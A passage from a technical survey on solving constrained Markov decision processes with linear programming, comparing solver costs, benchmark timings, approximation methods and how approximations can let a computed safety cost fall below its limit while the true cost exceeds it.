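| 20 | 1.05 million | 10.5 million | 1.4 gigabytes |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 10.7 billion | 1.4 terabytes |

Richard Bellman, who developed dynamic programming in the 1950s, called this growth the *curse of dimensionality*. The number of joint actions grows the same way when one controller directs several machines. Ten factory robots, each with three state-action pairs, have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint pairs, and twenty have about 3.5 billion.

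Sometimes a problem's structure prevents this explosion in variables. If the twenty robots do not affect one another and share only a limit on their expected total breakdowns, three variables per robot are enough, or 60 in total, because the expected total is the sum of the robots' individual expectations. But if they all share one repair crew, one robot's condition affects how long another stays broken, and the designer generally needs the joint model.

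The program needs a finite list of states, so continuous quantities must first be put on a grid. With 100 grid points per quantity, two quantities give 10,000 states, four give 100 million and six give a trillion. A robot arm with six joints, each with an angle and a velocity, has a trillion states even on a coarse grid with 10 points per quantity. Halving the grid spacing to improve accuracy multiplies that number by 2¹², or about 4,000.

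The program is much larger when the states are text. Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. If a state is a text of only 10 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 100,000¹⁰ = 10⁵⁰ states, about as many as the atoms in the Earth. No computer can store a variable for each one.

### Three difficulties behind one complaint

People who say linear programming scales poorly may mean that there are too many states, that the solver needs too much computation, or that the dynamics must be known in advance. Solving one of these problems may not help with the others.

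Large state spaces are a problem for every tabular method, including value iteration, which also needs a number for each state. In *Large-Scale Markov Decision Problems via the Linear Programming Dual*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2019) call both dynamic programming and linear programming infeasible for large state spaces. In their example, a network of queues, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of queues. Approximations with fewer variables address this problem but lose some accuracy.

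The solver's work is specific to linear programming. Two methods can start from the same states and coefficients but differ greatly in time and memory. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues reduce this work by replacing linear programming with variants of value iteration, but their method still computes a safety value for every state of the safety model. Their criticism of linear programming therefore explains why a faster solver helps, but not how to handle 10⁵⁰ states.

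Both linear programming and value iteration also require the transition probabilities for every state and action before they start. A model with 20 yes-or-no features and 10 actions needs 10.5 million probability distributions. Engineers can sometimes generate these from a simulator or the laws of physics. If the distributions must be estimated from experience, collecting the data may take much longer than solving the program, and faster hardware does not speed up the collection. Most of the data may also concern states that a good controller would never visit.

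### What each solver does in one step

One sweep of value iteration goes through each state-action pair and its possible successors once. For S states and A actions, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (1996) puts the work at A × S² operations, or fewer if the model is sparse. Apart from the model, the computer stores only one value per state. Each sweep multiplies the largest possible error by the discount factor γ, so reducing the error a millionfold takes about 130 sweeps for γ = 0.9 and about 13,800 for γ = 0.999.

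The *simplex method* moves from one corner of the feasible set to the next in steps called *pivots*. Without cost limits, each pivot changes the action in one state. For each pivot, the solver solves systems of linear equations with about as many unknowns as there are states, using a factorized matrix with up to S² entries if the model is dense. Rothberg (2026), in *Empirical Asymptotic Runtime Analysis of Linear Programming Algorithms*, notes that a typical solve takes thousands or millions of pivots. Each pivot depends on the result of the one before, so extra processor cores help little.

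*Policy iteration*, an algorithm designed for MDPs, computes the exact value of the current policy, switches all states at once to the actions that look best under those values, and repeats. According to Littman and colleagues, each round takes about S³ operations to compute the values and A × S² to make the switches. *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022) reports that the cubic term makes an exact version viable only for small problems.

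*Interior-point methods* avoid the corners of the feasible set and move through its inside. Narendra Karmarkar's 1984 method was the first of these proven to run in polynomial time. At each step, the solver finds a direction that improves the objective without running into a boundary. To do this, it builds a matrix with one row and one column for each constraint, factorizes it and solves the resulting equations. The entry for two states can be nonzero whenever a single action involves both. Factorization usually adds more nonzero entries, so a sparse model can produce a much denser matrix. In the worst case, the matrix has about S² nonzero entries, which take up 80 gigabytes for 100,000 states, and building it takes about S³ × A operations.

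Interior-point solvers usually need only tens of steps. For a dense model with 1,000 states and 10 actions, 30 steps take roughly 3 × 10¹¹ operations, compared with 1.3 × 10⁹ for 130 sweeps of value iteration. With a discount factor of 0.999, value iteration needs about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations, about half the interior-point total. Linear programming is therefore most competitive when value iteration converges slowly.

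*First-order methods* avoid factorizing large matrices. The most prominent one for linear programs is the *primal-dual hybrid gradient* method (PDHG). For a constrained MDP, it would keep a visit count for every state-action pair and a price for every flow equation and cost limit. In each step it does two things:

- It raises the visit counts of pairs that look profitable at current prices and lowers the others, replacing any negative count with zero.
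- It adjusts the prices according to how far the new counts violate the equations and limits.

Both updates consist mainly of multiplying the coefficient matrix by a vector, so a step takes about as much computation as a few sweeps of value iteration. But PDHG may need a very large number of steps.

| Method | Main work in one step, dense model | Memory beyond the model | Usual number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
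| Value iteration | S²A | S | Grows with 1/(1 − γ) |
| Simplex | S² for the equations, up to S²A to choose the pivot | Up to S² | Thousands to millions |
| Interior-point | Up to S³A | Up to S² | Tens |
| PDHG | A few times S²A | About SA | Often thousands or more |

### Small errors in the constraints

The solvers also differ in accuracy. Rothberg reports that the largest constraint violation in a solution, averaged over 43 standard test problems, is typically about 10⁻¹⁰ for simplex, 10⁻⁸ for interior-point methods and 10⁻⁴ for PDHG.

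An error of 10⁻⁴ can be serious in an MDP because flow conservation passes it from state to state. If the errors in the flow equations add up to ε over all states, the true visit counts of the recovered policy can differ from the computed ones by as much as ε/(1 − γ). With 10,000 states, an error of 10⁻⁴ in each equation and a discount factor of 0.99, this bound is 100, which equals the sum of all the visit counts. The errors usually partly cancel, but the solver's tolerance alone does not guarantee that the policy is safe. Wang (2017) likewise notes in *Randomized Linear Programming Solves the Discounted Markov Decision Problem* that when the program is solved approximately, a small error in it might lead to an arbitrarily large error in the policy. A designer can check the result by computing the recovered policy's expected cost directly, which needs no optimization.

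A procedure called *crossover* can turn an interior-point or PDHG solution into a corner solution, which for a constrained MDP restores the bound of one extra action per cost limit. But crossover works much like simplex and is nearly as hard to run in parallel. Rothberg adds that a less accurate starting point can make it much slower.

### Why polynomial time does not help

In 1995, according to Littman and colleagues, linear programming provided the only known proof that MDPs can be solved in time polynomial in the number of states, actions and bits per coefficient. The algorithms with this guarantee were then so slow that few people used them. Simplex was fast in practice, but some versions take exponentially many steps on specially constructed problems.

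Mary Melekopoglou and Anne Condon gave one such construction for a version of policy iteration that changes one state at a time, always the lowest-numbered state it can improve. In their family of MDPs, the starting policy and the best policy differ in a single action, but with N states the algorithm goes through 2^(N/2 − 2) policies before it finds the best one. For 100 states, that is about 3 × 10¹⁴ policies.

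Yinyu Ye later proved a better result for discounted problems without cost limits. As Wang reports it, policy iteration needs at most on the order of

(S²A / (1 − γ)) · log(S / (1 − γ))

rounds, regardless of how many bits the coefficients have. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and a discount factor of 0.9, this is about a billion rounds, ignoring constant factors. The bound rules out exponential growth in S, but it says little about how long a real problem takes.

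Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that solving MDPs is *P-complete*. P-complete problems are among the hardest solvable in polynomial time, and researchers consider it unlikely that massive parallelism can make them fast in the worst case. But the two also showed that efficient parallel algorithms exist for MDPs in which each action has only one possible outcome. Parallel hardware can still make each step of a solver much faster, even if the steps must run one after another.

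All of these results give running time in terms of S, the number of states. A model described by n yes-or-no features has 2ⁿ states, so each added feature multiplies the running time by eight if the time grows with S³, and still doubles it if the time grows only in proportion to S. A computer a thousand times faster would allow about three more features with the cubic method and ten more with the linear one.

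A better algorithm cannot avoid this in general. Littman proved in *Probabilistic Propositional Planning* (1997) that deciding whether a good enough plan exists is EXPTIME-complete when the input is a compact description by features. This rules out a polynomial-time algorithm even if P equals NP. Long horizons can cause similar trouble even if the designer lists all the states. *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that computing an optimal policy for a given horizon is EXPTIME-complete. This is because a horizon of a million steps takes only seven digits to write down. These are worst cases, and a particular model may have structure that makes it easy, as with the twenty independent robots.

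### Timings on MDP benchmarks

The most extensive comparison comes from *model checking*, which means checking by computer whether a formal model has a required property. In *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*, Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026) tested value iteration, policy iteration and ten linear-programming solvers on 80 MDPs. They computed the best or worst probability of reaching certain states, or an undiscounted expected total reward. Each run had 15 minutes, four processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory. The list of states had to fit into memory, and the recorded running times exclude building it, so they mainly measure the solvers' work.

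| Method | Correct | Incorrect | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | 74 | 5 | 1 |
| Gurobi (commercial) | 47 | 1 | 32 |
| COPT (commercial) | 44 | 1 | 35 |
| HiGHS (open source) | 38 | 1 | 41 |
| lp_solve (open source) | 6 | 0 | 74 |

The choice of solver matters almost as much as the choice between value iteration and linear programming. Splitting each model into parts and solving them one after another also helps. With this preparation, Gurobi correctly solved 60 of the 80 models in a separate test by Hartmanns and colleagues with a ten-minute limit. In another test, using 16 threads instead of four raised its score from 49 to 55. The simplex method solved 47 problems and the interior-point method 42, although only the interior-point method has a polynomial worst-case guarantee.

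Hartmanns and colleagues conclude that linear programming almost always performs worse than the alternatives, despite its better theoretical complexity. Their 2023 study had reached the same conclusion with a less varied set of models. *Value Iteration for Long-run Average Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) likewise calls the linear-programming approach "quite slow in practice". In *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), a tool based on linear programming was never the fastest of the three compared.

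Hartmanns and colleagues found one clear exception in 200 models from an application that monitors the risk of a running system. These models often return to their initial state, so value iteration converges slowly. It did clearly worse than the other two methods and gave many wrong answers.

Linear-programming solvers can also return wrong answers because of rounding, so a safety guarantee that is exact in theory can fail even in a very small model. Hartmanns and colleagues built a model with two chains of n states, in which the best policy has to succeed many times in a row to reach the end of a chain. The highest probability of reaching the target is 2/3. With default settings, Gurobi gave the right answer up to n = 18, but for longer chains it returned about 1/2. The smallest failing model has 39 states. At that length, the chance of completing the chain without a setback, 1/2ⁿ, is close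 to the solver's tolerance of 10⁻⁶. Tighter tolerances only move the failure to longer chains. Solvers that use exact fractions avoid such errors but are much slower. The exact version of SoPlex solved 10 of the 80 benchmarks, and Z3 solved one.

### Timings with cost limits

Cost limits are the main reason to use linear programming for safety, but the model-checking benchmarks have none. In *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024) timed solvers on randomly generated MDPs with 10 actions, 10 cost limits and a discount factor of 0.95. Each action could lead to 5% of the states in the sparse version and half of them in the dense version.

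Their own method handles the dynamics and the cost limits separately. It first solves an MDP without cost limits, with a penalty for moving far from the current visit counts. It then finds the nearest visit counts that satisfy the limits, ignoring the dynamics. It repeats these two steps, correcting for the difference between their results, and approaches a solution that satisfies both the dynamics and the limits. The first step uses the same matrix every time, so the computer factorizes it only once. The second step requires computing only one Lagrange multiplier per cost limit.

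| States | Successors per action | Gurobi | Operator splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% of states | 0.07 s | 0.39 s |
| 1,000 | 50% | 2.96 s | 0.63 s |
| 5,000 | 50% | 757 s | 10.6 s |
| 5,000 | 5% | 72 s | 11.9 s |

In the dense case, Gurobi took about 250 times as long with five times as many states, so its solve time grew faster than the cube of the number of states. The program with 5,000 states has only 50,000 variables, but about 125 million nonzero coefficients. Gurobi's solutions were typically 1 to 5% better, because operator splitting stops at medium accuracy. If no policy can meet the limits, operator splitting converges to a policy that comes closest and shows in which direction to relax the limits.

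These tests probably exaggerate the weakness of linear programming in physical systems. Even in the sparse version, each action can lead to 250 different states, whereas a robot on a grid can usually reach only a few neighbouring cells. Gurobi benefited greatly from sparsity, but operator splitting did not. The basic version of operator splitting also has a size limit, because factorizing one dense matrix for 100,000 states would take tens of gigabytes of memory. Grontas and colleagues suggest an iterative alternative for larger models but did not use it in their simulations.

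### Solvers for graphics processors

Since 2021, developers have concentrated on versions of PDHG, starting with the solver PDLP. PDHG's simple multiplications suit graphics processors (GPUs), which perform thousands of calculations at once. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) describes how PDLP overcame the traditional view that first-order methods are too inaccurate for general use. *D-PDLP* (2026) divides the work among several GPUs and credits PDHG-based solvers as the first to solve truly large-scale linear programs efficiently.

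GPU solvers have improved quickly. In *cuPDLPx*, Lu, Peng and Yang (2025) report that their solver ran 7 to 11.5 times as fast as an earlier GPU solver on two standard collections of problems. It also recognized all 334 test problems that had no solution or no finite optimum. This would matter for constrained MDPs, whose limits may be impossible to meet.

In *Reinforcement Learning to Accelerate Primal-Dual Hybrid Gradient for Linear Programming*, Sul, Oshin and Theodorou (2026) trained a policy to adjust the solver's settings as it runs. In their main tests, the solver with this policy reached a solution up to 16 times faster than MPAX, an existing solver. It also worked on transport problems with 10.24 million variables, nearly as many as in the linear program for an MDP with 20 yes-or-no features and 10 actions.

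That comparison covers only the number of variables. In a standard transport problem, each variable appears in two constraints, one for the sender and one for the receiver, whereas the variable for an action in an MDP appears in a constraint for each possible successor state, and there may be many. Each PDHG iteration also passes information along only one transition, so consequences many transitions away take many iterations to influence the solution. Tests on transport networks, power grids and general collections do not establish how well these solvers handle constrained MDPs with discount factors close to 1.

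GPU solvers are not always faster, either. *Evaluating a GPU-Enabled Solver for Scalable Unit Commitment in Large Power Grids* (2026), on deciding which power plants to run, cites earlier work in which PDHG was generally slower than simplex and interior-point methods, sometimes by only a factor of two. It estimates that a GPU could make PDHG about three times faster than those methods on one part of the problem. Rothberg judged in April 2026 that none of the three families of methods clearly dominates. For constrained MDPs, GPU solvers might extend the practical range from thousands of states to perhaps millions, if the model is sparse and moderate accuracy is enough. But adding ten yes-or-no features to the state would multiply the number of states by about a thousand, which would cancel that gain.

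### A pendulum with 3.3 million state-action pairs

In November 2026, Omidi and colleagues solved a linear program for an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor has to keep upright despite random disturbances. The state consists of the rod's angle and angular velocity. For every state on a grid, the program computes the highest achievable probability of keeping both quantities within set bounds forever. The grid has 201 by 201 points, or 40,401 states, and with 81 possible motor torques this gives about 3.3 million state-action pairs. The program has two unknowns per state and two inequalities per pair, for a total of about 81,000 unknowns and 6.5 million inequalities. Omidi and colleagues used the commercial solver MOSEK on a workstation with a 32-core processor and 256 gigabytes of memory, but did not report the running time.

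The program is easier to solve than it looks from these numbers. The grid extends beyond the permitted bounds, and every point outside them is *absorbing*, meaning the modelled pendulum stays there whatever the motor does. There, all 81 actions have the same effect and the probability of remaining safe is zero, so a solver can remove these states before the main calculation. The program also has a single objective and no separate cost limit, so value iteration could solve it too. The same paper's example with a safety limit, a ship crossing a river, is much smaller, with about 5,000 grid points and 41 steering angles. It ran on a laptop with 24 gigabytes of memory.

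Omidi and colleagues estimated the dynamics by simulating 100 random disturbances for each state-action pair, about 327 million steps in total, which they could do because they know the pendulum's equations of motion. They caution that the guarantees apply to the estimated grid model and do not automatically carry over to the continuous pendulum. The estimates are also rough. Under the interval formula they would need for a confidence guarantee, 90% confidence in all the intervals at once would require a margin of 0.30 on either side of each estimated probability, even with only one interval per pair.

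Putting the pendulum on a moving cart adds two quantities, the cart's position and velocity. At the same resolution, the model would have 1.6 billion states and 132 billion state-action pairs. Storing one 8-byte number for each pair would take about a terabyte, four times the workstation's memory.

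## 1985 to 2026: approximating the program to reach larger problems

An approximation uses a few hundred or a few thousand adjustable weights in place of a full table, such as the 132 billion visit counts for the pendulum on a cart. Designers can approximate either the values in the dual program or the visit counts in the original one. Either choice makes the program much smaller, but the resulting policy may no longer meet its safety limit.

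### Values as a weighted sum of chosen functions

In 1985, Paul Schweitzer and Abraham Seidmann proposed writing the value of a state as a weighted sum of functions that the designer picks in advance:

v(s) = w_1 φ_1(s) + … + w_m φ_m(s).

In a network of queues, φ_1 could be the constant 1, φ_2 the number of jobs in the first queue and φ_3 the square of that number. For a model with 20 yes-or-no features, a constant, one function per feature and one per pair of features make 211 functions. The dual program then has 211 weights instead of about a million values. The *approximate linear program* is the dual program with this sum in place of each v(s), so its inequalities become

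Σ_i w_i φ_i(s) ≥ r(s, a) − Σ_k λ_k c_k(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) Σ_i w_i φ_i(s′) for every pair (s, a).

The unknowns are the weights and the multipliers λ_k on the cost limits. The number of inequalities stays the same, at 10.5 million for 10 actions.

The result depends on how well the chosen functions can fit the true values v\*. For the program without cost limits, de Farias and Van Roy, in *Approximate Dynamic Programming via Linear Programming*, gave the first general error bound. The proof is in their full article, *The Linear Programming Approach to Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2003). Let ρ(s) be the weight of state s in the objective, with all weights adding up to 1, and let v̂ be the program's solution. Then

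Σ_s ρ(s) |v\*(s) − v̂(s)| ≤ 2 k_V · Σ_s ρ(s) V(s) · min_w max_s |v\*(s) − Σ_i w_i φ_i(s)| / V(s).

The left side is the average error. The last factor on the right is the error of the best possible fit, and the other factors limit how much worse the program can do. V is any weighted sum of the chosen functions that is positive everywhere and whose discounted expected value at the next step is below its present value, whatever the action. The factor k_V measures how clearly it meets this condition:

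k_V = max_s V(s) / (V(s) − γ max_a Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)).

The simplest choice is V = 1, which makes the bound 2/(1 − γ) times the error of the best possible fit, or 200 times that error when the discount factor γ is 0.99. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value exceeds 100, so the bound would guarantee nothing even for a fit accurate to 0.5 everywhere. A function V that is larger in remote states allows larger errors there and can give a much better bound. In a model of jobs passing through a line of queues, de Farias and Van Roy found a quadratic V for which the bound does not grow with the number of queues, under some stability assumptions.

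Any positive weights ρ lead to the same values in the exact program, but in the approximate program they determine how the errors are distributed across states. A designer should therefore give more weight to states that the controller will visit often, though these are hard to identify before the controller exists.

The bound also applies to values, whereas safety depends on the policy. A controller normally takes the action with the best immediate reward plus discounted approximate value, and de Farias and Van Roy left open how well such a policy performs. With a cost limit, the values don't determine how to choose between tied actions, as with the robot's two speeds.

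### Sampling the inequalities

Most of the inequalities have no effect on the solution, so a solver may be able to work with a random selection. De Farias and Van Roy tested this on a network of eight queues, using functions that were all polynomials of degree two in the queue lengths. If each queue held at most 50 jobs, there would be about 5 × 10¹³ states. Their program had 47 variables and used the inequalities for 5,000 sampled states. They tried three sampling distributions and kept the one whose policy did best. In a simulation of 50 million steps, the average number of jobs waiting under this policy was more than 10% lower than under the best of three standard scheduling rules.

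de Farias and Van Roy (2004), in *On Constraint Sampling in the Linear Programming Approach to Approximate Dynamic Programming*, proved that the number of samples needed for a nearly equally good solution does not depend on the number of inequalities. It grows only as a polynomial in the number of weights. The theorem requires suitable restrictions on the weights and an idealized sampling distribution. According to Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, the required number of samples depends on how often the *optimal* policy visits each state, which is part of what the designer is trying to find out.

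Sampling is a particular problem for safety. A good controller rarely visits the states just before a crash, so a distribution based on its visits rarely selects them. The solution may then violate the inequalities in these states, and its approximate values there can be badly wrong.

### Compressing the inequalities of a factored model

Guestrin, Koller and colleagues avoided sampling in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2003) by using a *factored* model, which describes the state by features that each depend directly on only a few others. In such a model, a small set of inequalities can replace the full set exactly.

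Suppose 30 machines stand in a row, each working or broken, and each machine's next condition depends on its own condition and that of its left neighbour. The designer uses one function per machine, and the reward is a sum over machines. For a fixed action, moving everything in the inequalities to one side gives

h_1(s_1) + h_2(s_1, s_2) + h_3(s_2, s_3) + … + h_30(s_29, s_30) ≤ 0 for all 2³⁰ states,

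where s_i is the condition of machine i, and each h_i is linear in the weights. It is enough for the largest possible sum to be at most zero, and this maximum can be found one machine at a time. Machine 1 appears only in the first two terms. The program therefore gets a new variable e_1(s_2) for each condition of machine 2, with

e_1(s_2) ≥ h_1(s_1) + h_2(s_1, s_2) for both values of s_1.

These four inequalities eliminate machine 1. The same step with e_2(s_3) ≥ e_1(s_2) + h_3(s_2, s_3) eliminates machine 2, and so on. In the end, 118 inequalities and 58 new variables replace the 1.07 billion inequalities without changing the solution.

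The compression fails when too many features interact. Removing a machine adds a variable for every combination of conditions of the machines that still share a term with it. If all 30 machines share a repair crew, each machine's chance of repair can depend on all the others, and the first removal requires 2²⁹ new variables. Local interactions can cause the same problem. In a square of 30 by 30 machines that affect only their neighbours, every order of removal eventually reaches a step that requires at least 2³⁰ new variables. A designer may then have to keep only the features that matter for safety.

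### Approximating the visit counts

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues approximate the occupancy measure instead of the values. They write the visit counts as

x(s, a) = θ_1 ψ_1(s, a) + … + θ_m ψ_m(s, a),

where the ψ_i are chosen functions and the θ_i are the unknown weights. They recover a policy from the counts as before, after replacing negative counts with zero.

There may be no weights that satisfy flow conservation in every state, so the method penalizes violations instead. It minimizes the expected loss plus H times the total violation, which adds up the sizes of all negative counts and flow-equation errors. Computing this sum would require a pass over all states, so at each step the algorithm samples one state-action pair and one state, uses them to estimate how the penalty changes with each weight, and adjusts the weights slightly.

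The work per step depends on the number of chosen functions, not directly on the number of states, but several other conditions have to hold:

- The number of steps grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the accepted error, so halving the error takes 16 times as many steps.
- The sampling distribution must cover the pairs where the functions are large. Otherwise the estimates become noisy and the algorithm needs more steps.
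- The flow equation for a state includes every pair that can lead to it, so the program must be able to list a state's predecessors. Many simulators only run forward.

In return, the guarantee ensures that the true loss of the recovered policy exceeds that of any other policy in the family by at most order √(that policy's violation) + ε. The guarantee is useful even if the family contains no nearly optimal policy, because it compares only policies within the family.

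Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the method on a problem with four queues, about a million joint states, four joint actions and no cost limit. They used 372 functions, roughly one for every 11,000 state-action pairs. The average number of waiting jobs fell as the algorithm ran, but the final policy was slightly worse than the one de Farias and Van Roy obtained by approximating values.

### A computed cost below the limit and a true cost above it

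Adding a cost limit to either method looks easy, since the expected cost is linear in the visit counts. But the counts give the true cost only if they satisfy flow conservation. Approximating the values weakens flow conservation too. By linear-programming duality, a program with m functions for the values enforces only m equations on the visit counts:

Σ_s φ_i(s) · (visits to s − starts in s − discounted arrivals in s) = 0 for i = 1, …, m.

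The factory robot from the second example, limited to 1 expected discounted broken step, shows the effect. If the only function is the constant 1, the program just requires the three visit counts to sum to 10. The best solution then assigns all ten visits to fast running and none to the broken state, even though running fast sometimes breaks the robot.

A much smaller error can also lead to an unsafe policy. Suppose the solver keeps the total visit count at exactly 10 but allows each flow equation to be off by 0.1. In the best solution, the visit count for the broken state is then 0.1 less than the discounted arrivals there, and the visit count for the working state is 0.1 more than the sum of its starts and discounted arrivals.

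| Flow conservation | Chance of running fast | Computed cost | True cost | Computed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.49 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| Off by 0.1 in each state | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 74.6 | 73.9 |
| Correct only in total | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.53 | 100.0 | 84.7 |

In both approximate cases, the computed cost is within the limit but the true cost exceeds it. The optimizer makes this more likely because it maximizes reward, and solutions that use the allowed error to undercount breakdowns can have higher reward.

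One remedy is to tighten the limit by the largest possible error. As with solver tolerances, a total error of ε″ in the flow equations can shift the visit counts by up to ε″/(1 − γ). Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove that negative counts add at most 3ε′/(1 − γ), where ε′ is the sum of their absolute values. Multiplying the total shift by the largest cost of any pair gives a safe margin. In the second row of the table, ε″ is 0.2 and the margin is 2, which is twice the limit, so a designer who relied on the formula could not approve any policy, even though the true error was only 0.09.

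### Which approximations bound the cost from above

To show that a policy is safe, a designer needs an upper bound on its true cost. The approximate program of de Farias and Van Roy gives a lower bound instead. They minimize costs, which reverses the inequalities, so any values that satisfy all of them lie at or below the lowest achievable cost. If this lower bound is above the limit, no policy can meet the limit; otherwise, a safe policy may or may not exist.

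Approximate values can give an upper bound if the designer first fixes the policy. Suppose a function u satisfies

u(s) ≥ Σ_a π(a | s) · (c(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) u(s′)) for every state s.

Then u(s) is at least the true expected cost of π from s. Repeatedly replacing u(s′) on the right with its own lower bound turns the right-hand side into the expected cost of more and more steps, plus a remainder that discounting shrinks to zero. Finding the smallest such u among weighted sums of chosen functions is again a linear program.

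The bound is valid even with poorly chosen functions, but it may be loose. For the robot that always runs slowly, a constant function gives an upper bound of 10 on a true cost of 0.43. Adding a function that equals 1 only in the broken state makes the bound exact. The inequality must hold in every state. If the solver checks only a sample of states, the computed bound may be lower than the true cost, so it no longer proves that the policy is safe. Factored compression preserves the proof if the policy also depends on few enough features.

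Visit counts allow another safe approximation. If each ψ_i is the occupancy measure of an actual policy, and the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, the mixture satisfies flow conservation exactly. Its true cost is the weighted average of the policies' costs, using the same weights. The linear program then has one variable per policy and needs only each policy's expected reward and costs. For the robot, mixing "always fast" and "always slow" reaches the optimum. In a larger problem, the best mixture may earn far less than the best safe policy. If the policies' costs are estimated by simulation, the designer also has to allow for sampling error.

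### Reaching a target safely in eight dimensions

*The Linear Programming Approach to Reach-Avoid Problems for Markov Decision Processes* (Kariotoglou, Kamgarpour and colleagues, 2014) applied approximate values directly to safety. In a *reach-avoid* problem, the controller maximizes the probability of reaching a target within a fixed number of steps without first leaving a safe region. The value of a state is this maximum probability, which is 1 in the target, 0 outside the safe region and, elsewhere, the highest expected value of the next state.

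They solve one linear program per time step, starting from the last. Each value function is a weighted sum of bell-shaped Gaussian functions, for which the expected value at the next step has an exact formula if the noise is also Gaussian. No grid is necessary, but continuous states and actions give infinitely many inequalities, so the method samples N of them according to the rule

N ≥ (2/ε) · (m + ln(1/β)).

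With m functions and confidence 1 − β, the solution then violates the inequalities on at most a fraction ε of the sampling distribution. Unlike the 2004 theorem, this rule works with any sampling distribution, but it guarantees less because it does not limit the size of the violations or the error in the values. With ε = 0.05, all the violations could lie next to an obstacle.

In the first test, a point had to reach a small box around the origin in five steps while staying inside a larger one. The point could move a limited distance along each axis, so the input had as many dimensions as the state. Kariotoglou and colleagues drew 100 starting points, simulated 100 runs from each, and compared the share of successful runs with the predicted probability.

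| State and input dimensions | Functions | Sampled pairs | Mean gap between predicted and simulated success | Time to solve each program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | 100 | 4,184 | 0.07 | 2 s |
| 3 + 3 | 500 | 20,184 | 0.10 | 50 s |
| 4 + 4 | 1,000 | 40,184 | 0.22 | 520 s |

Kariotoglou and colleagues wrote that no one had previously handled reach-avoid problems of this size. But a gap of 0.22 is very large for a safety probability, and the theory suggests that the prediction is too high. When the program includes every inequality, its value is an upper bound on the best achievable probability of success, so it understates the risk of failure. When the inequalities are sampled, the bound holds only approximately. A predicted success rate of 90% could therefore mean an actual rate of 68%.

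They also compared their policies with established heuristics. In a version with five obstacles and six dimensions, the heuristic enlarged the obstacles and planned a path around them for a noise-free point. The average difference between the two methods' success rates fell from 0.21 with 50 functions to 0.05 with 1,000. This suggests that more functions helped, but both methods could still be far from the optimum.

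The last test was a model race car taking a tight corner around an obstacle, with six state dimensions and two inputs. From a slow start, the method predicted a success probability of 0.98, and all 100 simulated runs succeeded. From a fast start, it predicted a probability of 1, and 99 of 100 succeeded. Kariotoglou and colleagues then ran the real car ten times from each start with precomputed inputs and reported that it drove through the corner successfully. These results are better evidence that the controller works than that the predicted probabilities are accurate, because even 100 successes in 100 runs are compatible with a failure rate of 3%, and ten in ten with a rate of 25%.

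### Low-rank dynamics

All these methods depend on someone choosing good functions. Recent work tries to learn them from data, under the assumption that the dynamics have *low rank*:

P(s′ | s, a) = f_1(s, a) g_1(s′) + … + f_q(s, a) g_q(s′),

where the rank q is small. In the simplest case, each action leads to one of q hidden situations, with probabilities f_i(s, a), and the situation alone determines the distribution g_i of the next state. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and rank 5, the model needs 55,000 numbers instead of 10 million. The expected value of the next state is also always a weighted sum of f_1 to f_q, whatever the policy. These are the functions that a designer would otherwise have to guess.

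Every finite model satisfies the assumption if q may be as large as the number of states, but even a simple model can need a q nearly that large. If a robot on a grid moves exactly one cell to the right when told to, almost every cell leads to a different next cell, so the rank is about as large as the number of cells.

*Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) gave guarantees for learning the functions f_i and g_i and a constrained policy together. In each round, its algorithm collects transitions, fits the low-rank model to all data so far and computes a new policy. It handles the constraint with a weight that it raises or lowers after each round, rather than by solving a linear program for the visit counts. It also adds a bonus for actions whose effects are still uncertain.

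Over K rounds, the total shortfall in reward and the total violation of the constraint grow roughly as

A q² √K / (1 − γ)²,

where A is the number of actions. The number of states does not appear, so the bound also covers continuous states, but it can come back through q. The average violation per round falls as 1/√K, which means that halving it takes four times as many rounds.

This rate applies only to the policies that the algorithm outputs. The algorithm achieves it by collecting data with completely random actions, and the rate excludes the harm those actions do. If exploratory actions count, the best total violation in the analysis grows as K^(3/4), so halving the average violation takes 16 times as many rounds. Both bounds also let safe rounds offset unsafe ones. For a second algorithm, Zhou and colleagues count only the excess in each unsafe round. With exploration included, that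 total grows as K^(7/8), and halving the average takes 256 times as many rounds. They state that none of these results guarantees safety in every round.

The theorems assume that the true dynamics are among a finite list of candidate models, that the algorithm can find the best-fitting candidate exactly, and that it can plan exactly in the learned model. With low rank, the amount of data required does not depend on the number of states, but the planning problem may still be too large to solve.

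The tests were small. The first had 10 states, two actions and a single run. The algorithm violated its constraint much less than a similar method without constraints, but earned less reward. For larger problems, Zhou and colleagues built a version with neural networks, which the theorems do not cover, and trained it on three simulated robot tasks from the Safety Gym benchmark with three random seeds each. Average costs were lower than for the same method without learned functions, falling from 27.9 to 16.5, from 32.2 to 12.1 and from 13.0 to 10.9. These figures exclude failed runs, and Zhou and colleagues call them the "completed positive results". The average reward also improved but stayed slightly below zero in all three tasks. Progress toward the goal earns positive reward, so the lower costs may come partly from robots that hardly advanced.

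## 2007 to 2026: limiting the probability of failure instead of the average cost

Limiting the expected number of unsafe steps also limits the probability of failure, but it rules out some policies that are safe enough. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, consider runs with steps 0 to T and an accepted failure probability δ. They require the average share of time in safe states to be at least 1 − δ/(T + 1), which allows at most δ unsafe steps per run on average.

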